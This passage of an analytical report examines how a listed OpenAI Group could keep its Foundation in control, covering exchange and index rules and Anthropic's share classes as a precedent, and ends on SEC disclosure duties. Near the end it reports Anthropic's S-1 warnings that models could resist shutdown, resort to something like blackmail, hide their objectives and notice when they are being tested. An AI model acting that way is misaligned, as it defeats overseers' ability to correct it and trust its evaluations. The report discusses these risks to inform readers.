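OpenAI Group would need to make any change that strengthens the Foundation's control before trading begins. If it later abolished the two-thirds vote that can remove a director, it would probably breach the exchange's voting policy. The Foundation gets no similar protection because its Class N stock is not publicly traded, and neither exchange's voting policy would stop the Foundation from giving that stock up.

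Unlike the Foundation, some controlling holders need a new arrangement to sell ordinary shares without losing control. LexBlog describes a Teamsters pension fund's lawsuit against one such plan, which would have let a controlling holder sell shares while always keeping 55% of the votes.

### The controlled-company exemption

Both exchanges normally require that independent directors make up a majority of the board, decide executive pay and oversee board nominations. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors, is exempt from all three requirements.

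The test counts only votes for directors, and the Foundation alone fills every seat. OpenAI Group should therefore qualify even if Class N is a single share with no vote on anything else. If the test counted votes on every subject, the Foundation's stake of about 22% would fall well short. The other shareholders' power to remove directors should not affect the result, because removing a director is different from electing one.

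An exchange might object that the Foundation "appoints" directors and does not "elect" them. That objection seems unlikely to succeed, because the exchange would then have to treat OpenAI Group as an ordinary company even though its public shareholders could not elect any directors. Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, according to The Tech Portal.

The controlled-company exemption would make little difference to the Foundation's power. Both exchanges already excuse a company from the nomination rules for any board seat that someone else has a legal right to fill. Without the exemption, OpenAI Group would need a majority of independent directors, but a director can sit on the Foundation's board and still count as independent. If OpenAI Group used the exemption, public shareholders would mainly lose the guarantee that independent directors set executive pay. The exemption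 is optional, so OpenAI Group could choose to keep that guarantee.

### Who could sit on the audit committee

Controlled companies must still have an independent audit committee. SEC Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*) bars exchanges from listing a company without one. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must also give employees a way to raise concerns about the accounts anonymously, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

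Every member of the audit committee must sit on the listed company's board, so Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are only observers at OpenAI Group, could not serve. Members must also be independent, which means they may not accept consulting, advisory or similar fees from the company apart from their pay as directors, or be "affiliated" with it. Being affiliated broadly means controlling the company or belonging to an organization that does.

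The second test does not necessarily disqualify the nine people who sit on both boards, even though the Foundation controls OpenAI Group. The rule exempts directors who sit on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate if they meet the other independence requirements at both organizations and receive only ordinary board pay from each.

Most of OpenAI's shared directors could therefore probably serve, but Altman could not because he is OpenAI's chief executive. David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that buy from OpenAI, but those purchases are not fees paid to the directors. Either man would fail the test if his company also gave OpenAI financial advice for a fee, because advisory fees paid to an executive's firm count as paid to him. The exchanges further limit business between a company and its directors' employers, so OpenAI would have to check each case.

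A newly listed company needs one independent committee member at first, a majority after 90 days and a fully independent committee after a year. It must tell shareholders if it uses this grace period, but not if it relies on the exception for shared directors.

That exception may matter to public shareholders because both exchanges require the audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review deals with related parties, which would include the Foundation. A committee made up of directors who also sit on the Foundation's board could satisfy the SEC's rule and still be poorly placed to protect public shareholders in a deal with the Foundation.

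### What the index providers require

An index provider decides which stocks belong in its index and how much weight each one gets. The table shows how the main providers treat a very large IPO.

| Index or provider | Voting rights | Free float | Profit | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | No bar on multiple share classes since 2023 | At least 10% of the shares | Positive in the latest quarter, and over the last four combined | 12 months |
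| Nasdaq-100 | No test | A small float can reduce the stock's weight | No test | 15 trading days, if the company would rank in the top 40 |
| FTSE Russell | Public normally needs more than 5% of the votes | For fast entry, the float's value must rank in the top 500 | No test | Five trading days |
| MSCI | No test in its main indexes | The float must be valuable enough | No test | Early entry for large IPOs; seven trading days for Anthropic |

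The information on fast entry to the Nasdaq-100 and FTSE Russell indexes comes from Morningstar, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*.

Index providers' different rules on voting rights date largely from Snap's IPO. In 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, stopped admitting companies with multiple share classes but kept those already in the index. It ended this ban in April 2023. FTSE Russell instead required public shareholders to hold a minimum share of the votes, while MSCI kept such companies in its main indexes and created separate ones that take voting rights into account.

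FTSE Russell's 5% rule is the only one of these that might now keep OpenAI out, but it's unclear how strictly FTSE Russell applies it. SpaceX joined the Russell 1000, FTSE Russell's index of large American companies, about a week after its June debut. CNA's *Why SpaceX faces a longer wait to join S&P 500* (2026) cites a Reuters calculation that put the company's float at only 3% to 4%. Even if every share had one vote, a float that size would have carried less than 5% of the votes. FTSE Russell may have relaxed the rule for large IPOs, or it may count more holders as public.

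### How the 2026 changes affected SpaceX

Nasdaq and FTSE Russell shortened their waiting times for index entry this year because companies were reaching enormous valuations before they listed. Nasdaq had previously required at least three months of trading before adding a company. The argument for the change is that an index should reflect the market, and a trillion-dollar company is a large part of the market from its first day of trading.

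In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed cutting its own waiting period to six months and dropping the profit and float tests for any company at least as large as the 100th largest in its total-market index. That threshold was $112 billion at the end of 2025, and every company that large was already in the S&P 500. The proposed exceptions would therefore have applied mainly to very large newcomers such as SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI.

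Critics said fast entry would make funds buy shares before the market had set a reliable price. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a campaign group, argued that if S&P adopted the exceptions, regulators should reconsider whether index providers are investment advisers. On 4 June S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three changes for the S&P 500, saying that size alone did not justify an exception.

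The indexes' rules were far apart by the time SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June. SpaceX, which lost $4.9 billion in 2025, joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, as The Straits Times' *SpaceX set to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) had reported it would. The S&P 500 will not consider the company before June 2027, and SpaceX will still need a profit and a float of at least 10% to join.

Anthropic has had to wait slightly longer than SpaceX to join some indexes because it listed just before their scheduled December reviews. It was due to join MSCI's global indexes on 30 November and FTSE Russell's on 21 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Nasdaq confirmed on 3 December that Anthropic would also join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

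### When OpenAI could enter

OpenAI could join the Nasdaq-100 only if it listed on Nasdaq. At a valuation near its autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would easily rank in the top 40 and could join about three weeks after listing, despite its losses.

OpenAI's entry to other indexes would depend more on the size of the sale. A $20 billion IPO would create a float of about 1.6%. S&P's total-market index now accepts a company with a float under 10% if that float is worth at least a tenth of the total value of the 100th largest company. Based on that company's value at the end of 2025, the minimum would be about $11 billion, so OpenAI would qualify and could enter within weeks.

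FTSE Russell's fast entry is less certain. A company must be worth at least $22.7 billion to join the S&P 500, which suggests the 500th largest float could be near $20 billion. If OpenAI's float fell just short of that, OpenAI would have to wait for a scheduled review. MSCI also tests the value of the float, so a small share sale could delay entry there too.

OpenAI would have to wait much longer to join the S&P 500. If it lists in the first half of 2027, it cannot enter before the first half of 2028. It should pass the float test easily by then, because lock-ups will have ended and the Foundation and Microsoft together probably own less than half the shares. The profit test is much harder because OpenAI's losses are so large. Even if OpenAI passed every test, the S&P committee could still decline to add it.

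### Buyers who cannot leave

At the end of April, American index funds that invest in domestic shares held about $14.4 trillion, compared with $8.2 trillion in funds whose managers choose stocks, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Other Mega IPOs Denied Fast Index Entry*. An index fund manager might think that weak voting rights make a stock worth 10% less, but still has to buy it at the market price.

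Index fund buying can reduce the discount for weak voting rights even if nobody's opinion of those rights changes. Suppose OpenAI Group sells 100 shares. Some investors would pay $96 but want a total of only 71 shares, while everyone else would pay at most $90. To sell all 100, OpenAI Group has to charge $90. If index funds will buy the other 29 at any price, it can charge $96. In practice, index funds usually buy after the first day, but other investors will pay more in the IPO if they expect to sell to those funds soon.

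The 29 shares in the example match an estimate for Anthropic. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, reported a forecast by the research firm Intropic that index funds could buy the equivalent of 29% of the shares sold in Anthropic's IPO. The bank Berenberg expected these funds to buy more than $19 billion of shares in the first month. Despite this expected buying, Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within days, before most of the purchases were due.

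OpenAI would also miss the largest group of index-fund buyers at first, because it could not count on purchases by funds that track the S&P 500 until it became profitable. These funds hold about $7.5 trillion. By S&P's estimates, a stock with a $20 billion float would have a weight of 0.036% in the index, so the funds would buy about $2.7 billion of it, or 13% of the float.

Index funds would make it somewhat easier for the Foundation to resist investor pressure. If OpenAI Group halted a model and its shares fell, the stock's weight in most indexes would fall with the price, so the funds would not need to sell. They would also buy part of any later share sale. S&P can quickly update a company's share count after an offering of at least $1 billion, which would prompt these purchases. OpenAI could raise some money from index funds even after a halt that other investors disliked.

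But index funds would be just as unable to sell their shares if the Foundation abandoned the mission. The S&P 500's profit test could also pressure OpenAI Group, because a halt that caused a quarterly loss might delay its entry into the index. This pressure would ease once it joined, since S&P does not automatically remove a company that later loses money.

### Time limits on special shares

Large investors that cannot sell a stock usually rely on their votes to influence the company, so many of them want special voting shares to expire. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, asked both exchanges to require a return to one share, one vote within seven years of an IPO, according to IR Impact's *CII petitions exchanges for dual-class sunsets* (2018). The council's own policy favoured three to five years. Neither exchange adopted the rule.

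The council, the British pension manager Railpen and several American pension funds have since formed the Investor Coalition for Equal Votes to press companies on voting rights before they list. The coalition (2024) argues that shareholders should have a say in proportion to what they own, and that their scrutiny leads to better results over time. A chapter by the law firm Cravath sets out the view that special votes can protect an innovative founder from short-term pressure, but that this benefit may fade as the company matures.

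If the seven-year rule covered OpenAI and the company listed in 2027, the Foundation would lose Class N's special powers by 2034. It would then hold perhaps a fifth of the votes, and other shareholders could elect the whole board against its wishes.

Investors could argue that OpenAI needs a time limit on special voting rights more than most companies do. A founder with special votes usually has a large fortune invested in the company, but the Foundation need not keep any ordinary shares. The Foundation could also exist forever, whereas a founder eventually retires or dies. Shareholders do not elect the Foundation's directors, so public investors could not replace directors who stopped putting the mission first.

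The main argument against a time limit is that the Foundation's control exists to keep OpenAI Group to a mission that has no end date, and does not depend on any one person's talent. The power to halt a dangerous model could matter more in 2034 than in 2027. A fixed date could also weaken control well before it arrived. Directors who expected public shareholders to choose the next board would have a reason to please them early, and investors who opposed a halt could wait for the deadline.

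A time limit would also give control to people with no duty to the mission. This makes sense if the aim is to protect investors' money, but it is a poor remedy for a charity that has neglected its purpose. Replacing the Foundation's directors, or transferring Class N to another charity with the same mission, would be better. OpenAI could answer some of the investors' concerns with a regular independent review of how the Foundation uses its powers, without setting a date when the Foundation must give them up.

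## Anthropic's listing as the nearest precedent

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 accepted special voting rights with no fixed end date. No other developer of the most advanced AI models has listed with a mission-based body choosing most of its board, so the sale is the closest precedent for a listing that keeps the OpenAI Foundation in control. The precedent is imperfect because Anthropic's founders also have special votes and, with the employees' help, can overrule the mission-based body.

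### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October, calls the company's structure "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, three of which carry no claim on its money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| Anthropic's Class N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
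| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the remaining board seats | None |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of particular people. That aim is to help Anthropic balance profit against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, and one was empty when Anthropic filed. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine,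 the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

None of the four trustees is an AI researcher, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its powers are also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the S-1. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

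The number of votes held by the Class F share adjusts to keep its percentage of the total constant. If the Class A shares have 499 votes in total, the Class F share has 501. If Anthropic then sells enough stock to double the Class A votes to 998, the Class F share has 1,002. Many founders instead hold shares with a fixed ten votes each, so new stock gradually dilutes their voting power.

The founders have more than 50.1% of the vote because they also own Class A stock. Those shares give each founder about 1.6% of the total vote after the IPO, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with Class F, that gives the seven founders about 61% of the vote on general matters.

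The seven founders decide by majority how to vote Class F, so any four of them are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If only three remained, two would be enough. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 60% support among Class A shares would then get 60% of the Class F votes and pass. This is the main situation in which public shareholders could decide a vote, although the founders would still own more than a fifth of the Class A stock.

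### When the founders can overrule the trust

In the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Michael Hiltzik called the outcome of a dispute between the trustees and the founders over safety one of the murkier aspects of the structure. If the trustees concluded that the founders had stopped taking safety seriously, the trust could replace the directors it appoints, and the new majority could dismiss Amodei. The founders couldn't vote those directors out, because Class F shares carry no vote on the trust's seats.

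Mowshowitz, however, reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. That probably explains why Anthropic created Class E, which gives staff no money and a vote on only a few matters. Critics had complained for years that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that the company hadn't published the details. Requiring the employees' support makes an override harder than if 50.1% were enough.

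Employees are an uncertain check. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, but they also own stock and work for the founders. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure from employees, who would also have a formal vote.

There is a case for letting someone overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) described a paper that warns of the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that the guardians of a company's mission will harm investors and defeat the mission too. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. If a group like that goes wrong, nobody can replace it. Anthropic's founders could correct a misguided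 trust if they could persuade the staff.

Anthropic argues for founder control on the grounds that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. But each founder's holding was worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, so each would still have about $4 billion after the donations. This makes the founders much less disinterested than the trustees.

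### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' control ends if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F shares. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Together, the two periods last about a year and a half. Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times, put the delay at about three years, but the International Business Times account is more detailed and probably right.

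Anthropic's Class T stock has no end date, so the trust would still choose most of the board. Class A shareholders could vote on the other seats, but the board would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Investors would therefore need several annual elections to change even the seats they could vote on. Public shareholders would gain less from this arrangement than from the time limits that investor groups want.

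The trust, by contrast, would become more powerful. The founders and employees would have lost their special votes, so the override that Mowshowitz describes should disappear. He expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T ends or passes to a holder who is not bound by the mission. In the second case, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit, according to The Standard. As with any PBC, those provisions would leave the directors a lot of discretion, so a hostile holder could choose directors who gave the public benefit very little weight.

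### Which company's control is stronger

On formal power, OpenAI's structure comes out ahead. Anthropic's has the advantage in independence and finances.

| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic | Stronger mission control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority; the founders' votes normally decide the rest | OpenAI |
| Founders' special votes | None | 50.1% on general matters, and an override of the trust with employees | OpenAI |
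| Power to halt a model | A Foundation committee can require it | The trust can act only through directors it elects | OpenAI |
| Attorneys general | Commitments to California and Delaware | No comparable agreement | OpenAI |
| Separation from management | Nine of eleven Foundation directors also sit on the company's board | A separate trust, meant to be independent | Anthropic |
| Mission body's financial stake | About 22% | None | Anthropic |
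| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion loss on about $10 billion of revenue | $567 million loss on $17.0 billion of revenue | Anthropic |

The most important difference from OpenAI is the votes held by Anthropic's founders. At OpenAI, no founder or group of employees can outvote the Foundation, and Altman's influence comes from his job and his seats on both boards. If the Foundation and Anthropic's trust each wanted to replace a chief executive who refused to delay a dangerous model, the Foundation could do so more easily. But founders who care about safety can also protect the mission from a weak or misguided trust, a protection OpenAI lacks. Whether the founders' votes strengthen Anthropic's mission depends on the founders themselves, so an outsider can't settle the question by reading the S-1.

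The Foundation can also act through its Safety and Security Committee, without changing the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. The Standard reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But they are directors of the company, and the trustees can't give them orders.

Anthropic has been a company since its founding in 2021, so it never needed attorneys general to approve a conversion from a charity. OpenAI did, and the attorneys general, who have no interest in its share price, can now enforce its promises to them on the public's behalf. If Anthropic's founders and employees weakened the trust, no government official would have an equivalent agreement to enforce.

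The Foundation's financial stake is harder to judge because it gives the charity money and ordinary votes but also exposes it to falls in the share price. Anthropic's trust owns one share with no economic rights, so it would lose nothing if the price fell. Anthropic also has a Public Benefit Fund, which according to Lichtenberg holds roughly 5% of the company in the form of 846.8 million Class N shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, but they carry no general vote and so give nobody a say over the board.

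Anthropic can also resist investors more easily because it needs their money less. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a small operating loss in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to a surge in spending on temporary computing capacity. Anthropic lost about three cents for every dollar of revenue that quarter, while OpenAI lost about $1.35, counting stock pay. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half came mostly from an accounting rule that raised the recorded cost of notes investors could convert into stock as the company's valuation rose.

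That advantage may not last. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November listed contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. This is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Many of the commitments run for years, but Anthropic has to pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it. If growth stalled, the company might have to raise more money from investors, and its directors would then care much more about the share price.

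The Foundation has more power to stop OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has to stop Anthropic, but the Foundation's directors have more reasons than the trustees not to use it. An independent majority on the Foundation's board would remove much of this weakness. Anthropic would have to rewrite its share classes to give its trust the same powers.

### What the sale shows about investors

Investors who bought Anthropic's Class A shares generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or the election of a director "regardless of how they vote", according to the company's S-1. Hiltzik wrote in the Los Angeles Times that they could do "nothing" if management proved unequal to its job.

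Investors still bought the stock. The sale raised $81.3 billion, including the founders' shares, at $83 a share. The stock opened 34% above that price and closed its first day 17% above it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock, but if any did, demand from other investors offset it.

Reports of Anthropic's total value can make the stock's performance look better or worse than it was, because some count only existing shares and others use the fully diluted count. At the first day's close, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or nearly $1.8 trillion fully diluted. A later value of about $1.4 trillion is probably fully diluted. It would imply a share price of about $77 on that basis, compared with about $106 if it counted only existing shares, and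 the stock had already closed below $83 on 24 November.

These prices can't show how much investors would have paid for the same company with ordinary voting rights. The highest estimates of Anthropic's fair value fell by about $700 billion in the weeks before the pricing. Reuters had already reported the founders' control in September, so the drop had little to do with governance. A 10% discount for weak voting rights would be about $150 billion, which would be hard to detect in a drop that large.

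Anthropic has two economic classes of stock, Class A, which has a vote, and Class N, which does not. Their market prices can't be compared to measure the price of a vote, because Class N isn't listed and generally converts into Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. Even if both traded, the price gap might be close to zero, because a Class A vote can hardly ever change a result. The vote would be worth little however much investors disliked the founders' control.

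Data on other listings have a similar problem. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 involved more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal voting rights may have helped by protecting good founders. But founders with the most promising companies can also insist on terms that others could not get, and Anthropic was one of the most sought-after companies ever to list.

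The buyers also seem to have had little reason to expect an active trust. Anthropic warned them that its mission might hurt the value of their shares, but Mowshowitz argues that the S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. Investors who read it that way accepted a trust they expected to leave the business alone, so their demand is weak evidence of how they would react if the trust replaced directors to stop a profitable model.

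For OpenAI, the sale is most useful as a bargaining argument. If underwriters claim that nobody will buy unless the Foundation's Class N stock expires, OpenAI can point to Anthropic's Class T, which has no end date. The underwriters could reply that Anthropic was close to breaking even and that its founders had most of their wealth in the stock. OpenAI's quarterly losses exceed its revenue, and it would be controlled by a charity that could put safety ahead of profit. The underwriters might accept the Foundation's control and still ask for a much lower price.

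## What a listed AI developer must disclose about risk

Anthropic gave investors 93 pages of warnings, including one about the survival of humanity, before they accepted its weak voting rights. American securities law requires a risk section in an S-1 but leaves the company considerable choice about its contents. Companies must disclose certain items at certain times and may not mislead investors, but they have no general duty to disclose everything important. A listed OpenAI Group would have to publish far more than it does now, but it could still lawfully withhold some information that outsiders would badly want.

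### When a fact is material

Most disclosure duties cover only material facts. The Supreme Court defined these in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A shareholder had complained that a company asked its shareholders to approve a sale to a buyer that already owned about a third of it, without explaining how much control the buyer had. The lower court had treated any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important as material. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. With a lower standard, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote, nervous managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

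In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company, so even an unlikely event can be material if it is big enough. Basic, an industrial manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks while the talks were going on, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court applied this test rather than naming a fixed stage at which merger talks become material.

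OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion this autumn. If a company worth that much has a 1% chance in a given year of an accident that would destroy 40% of its value, the expected loss is $5 billion, or 0.4% of the company. Many investors would consider that unimportant. If its staff then conclude from tests of a new model that the chance is 5%, the expected loss rises to $25 billion, or 2% of the company, and investors would probably want to know. But courts don't use arithmetic to decide whether a risk is material, and nobody can measure such chances precisely, so lawyers could conclude that a frightening test result is too speculative to report.

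The materiality test is hard to apply to the risk of human extinction. Judges ask what an investor would want to know before trading or voting, but someone who sells OpenAI shares to buy government bonds is no safer from extinction than before. A smaller disaster is easier to treat as material because investors would survive it and lose money when lawsuits, lost customers or a ban lowered the share price.

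*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Because he said so publicly, the figure is already part of the total mix of information available to investors, and leaving it out of a prospectus would not hide it from them. If he had shared a much higher estimate only with his board, omitting it would be harder to justify.

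### Silence and half-truths

A company may have no duty to disclose a fact, even a material one. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) involved a company, Macquarie, that owned storage tanks, many of them for a high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted limits on sulphur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for the oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limits in its filings. In 2018 it announced that its storage business had shrunk, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to mention the coming limits.

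A unanimous Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

Despite the ruling, buyers can still sue under a different law if an S-1 omits a required fact, and the SEC can still punish a company that leaves required items out of any filing.

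Spending on safety shows how the distinction might apply to an AI developer. In an early version of its prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not give its cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic has said elsewhere that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. SEC rules do not specifically require that figure, so a company that says nothing about its safety effort can usually leave it out. If the company claimed in the same document that safety dominated its research, omitting the 6% figure would make that claim a half-truth at best.

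### What the company must file

| Document | When | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Before the IPO | Material risks, known trends, governance, deals with insiders and important contracts |
| Form 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters | New accounts, known trends and material changes to the risk factors |
| Form 10-K | Every year | A full set of risk factors, and how the company manages cyber risk |
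| Proxy statement | Before the annual shareholder meeting | Directors, executive pay and the board's role in overseeing risk |
| Form 8-K | Usually within four business days of a listed event | Events such as a director's departure or a material cyber incident |
| Public benefit statement | At least every two years | How a PBC has served its stated benefit and the people it affects |

A company must use the risk factors section to describe what makes its shares speculative or risky. It must group the risks under headings, put generic ones at the end and add a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages. The SEC does not ask for probabilities or test results, so a company can describe a danger accurately without giving readers a way to judge its size. Governance can also be a risk factor. Anthropic gave its governance structure a separate heading in the section, and OpenAI would presumably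 do the same for the Foundation's control.

Management's discussion and analysis can be more revealing. Executives use it to explain the company's results and describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect them. If a pause in training were likely to delay a model that OpenAI needed to meet its forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, executives would have to discuss the effect.

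The rules on related parties would help people understand the Foundation. A company must report deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a holder of more than 5% of its voting shares has a material interest. OpenAI Group would probably have to describe the free staff and technology it supplies to the Foundation. It would also have to file important contracts as exhibits, and contracts with a major shareholder generally count unless they are insignificant. The unpublished contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's powers would probably become public this way, and investors could learn more from it about who can stop a model than from the company's risk warnings. OpenAI could still black out terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential.

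SEC staff can ask for more detail before a filing becomes public. Anthropic confidentially amended its draft five times, according to National Law Review, and still left its table of contractual obligations blank until a week after the public filing. Its discussion of risks grew from about 80 pages in the early version to 93 in the public one. Questions from the SEC may explain some of the growth, but companies also revise their filings for their own reasons.

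After the IPO, OpenAI would have to report certain events on Form 8-K, but no item on the form specifically covers an AI safety incident, a halted model or a pause in training. The stock exchanges' rules come closer to a general duty to disclose. Nasdaq tells its companies to disclose promptly any material information that would affect the value of their shares, and the NYSE has a similar policy. But both let companies wait in some circumstances, and investors generally can't sue over a breach. The SEC's pending proposal for half-yearly reports would lengthen the gaps between regular updates, so investors would rely more on 8-Ks and the exchanges' rules.

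The public benefit statement is the only document in the table that must directly address a company's effects on other people. Delaware requires a PBC to give the statement to stockholders but not to publish it, which matters little once the company is listed and anyone can buy a share. The statement can still lack substance. Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

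### Anthropic's risk factors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They fill 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which also develops AI, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, but few companies have had to include anything like Anthropic's.

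Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that some of its staff share the concern, according to Nolan.

Anthropic was more specific about misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It said models could resist shutdown or resort to something like blackmail to keep running. Its models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the early version, it also said that a model may notice when staff are testing it, which limits what the tests can show. An investor could learn more from these admissions than from the warning about extinction, because they concern the quality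 of Anthropic's evidence that its models are safe.

Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could damage that work or pass its flaws on to later models, where staff would struggle to find them. Anthropic might also develop new models faster than it can evaluate them. The S-1 warns investors about this kind of self-improvement, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as making it the core of the business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

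Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so if an accident bankrupted the company, the victims would bear much of the losses.

Anthropic promised little about its own safety work. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may discover some abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry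 does too. The Los Angeles Times noted that Anthropic also could not assure investors that it would achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treats alignment as a routine problem. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from sources such as court cases and investigations. By his account, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that people who rely on it may lose their skills. He wants the company to publish a second statement, about risks to the public.

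Anthropic could have written more forcefully about extinction, as Mowshowitz would like, without any change in the law. Chakravorti, however, is asking for something securities law was not designed to provide. The SEC requires a company to tell investors about harm to others when that harm might also hurt the company, so a developer may never disclose a harm for which nobody can sue or regulate it.

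### Risks that have already happened

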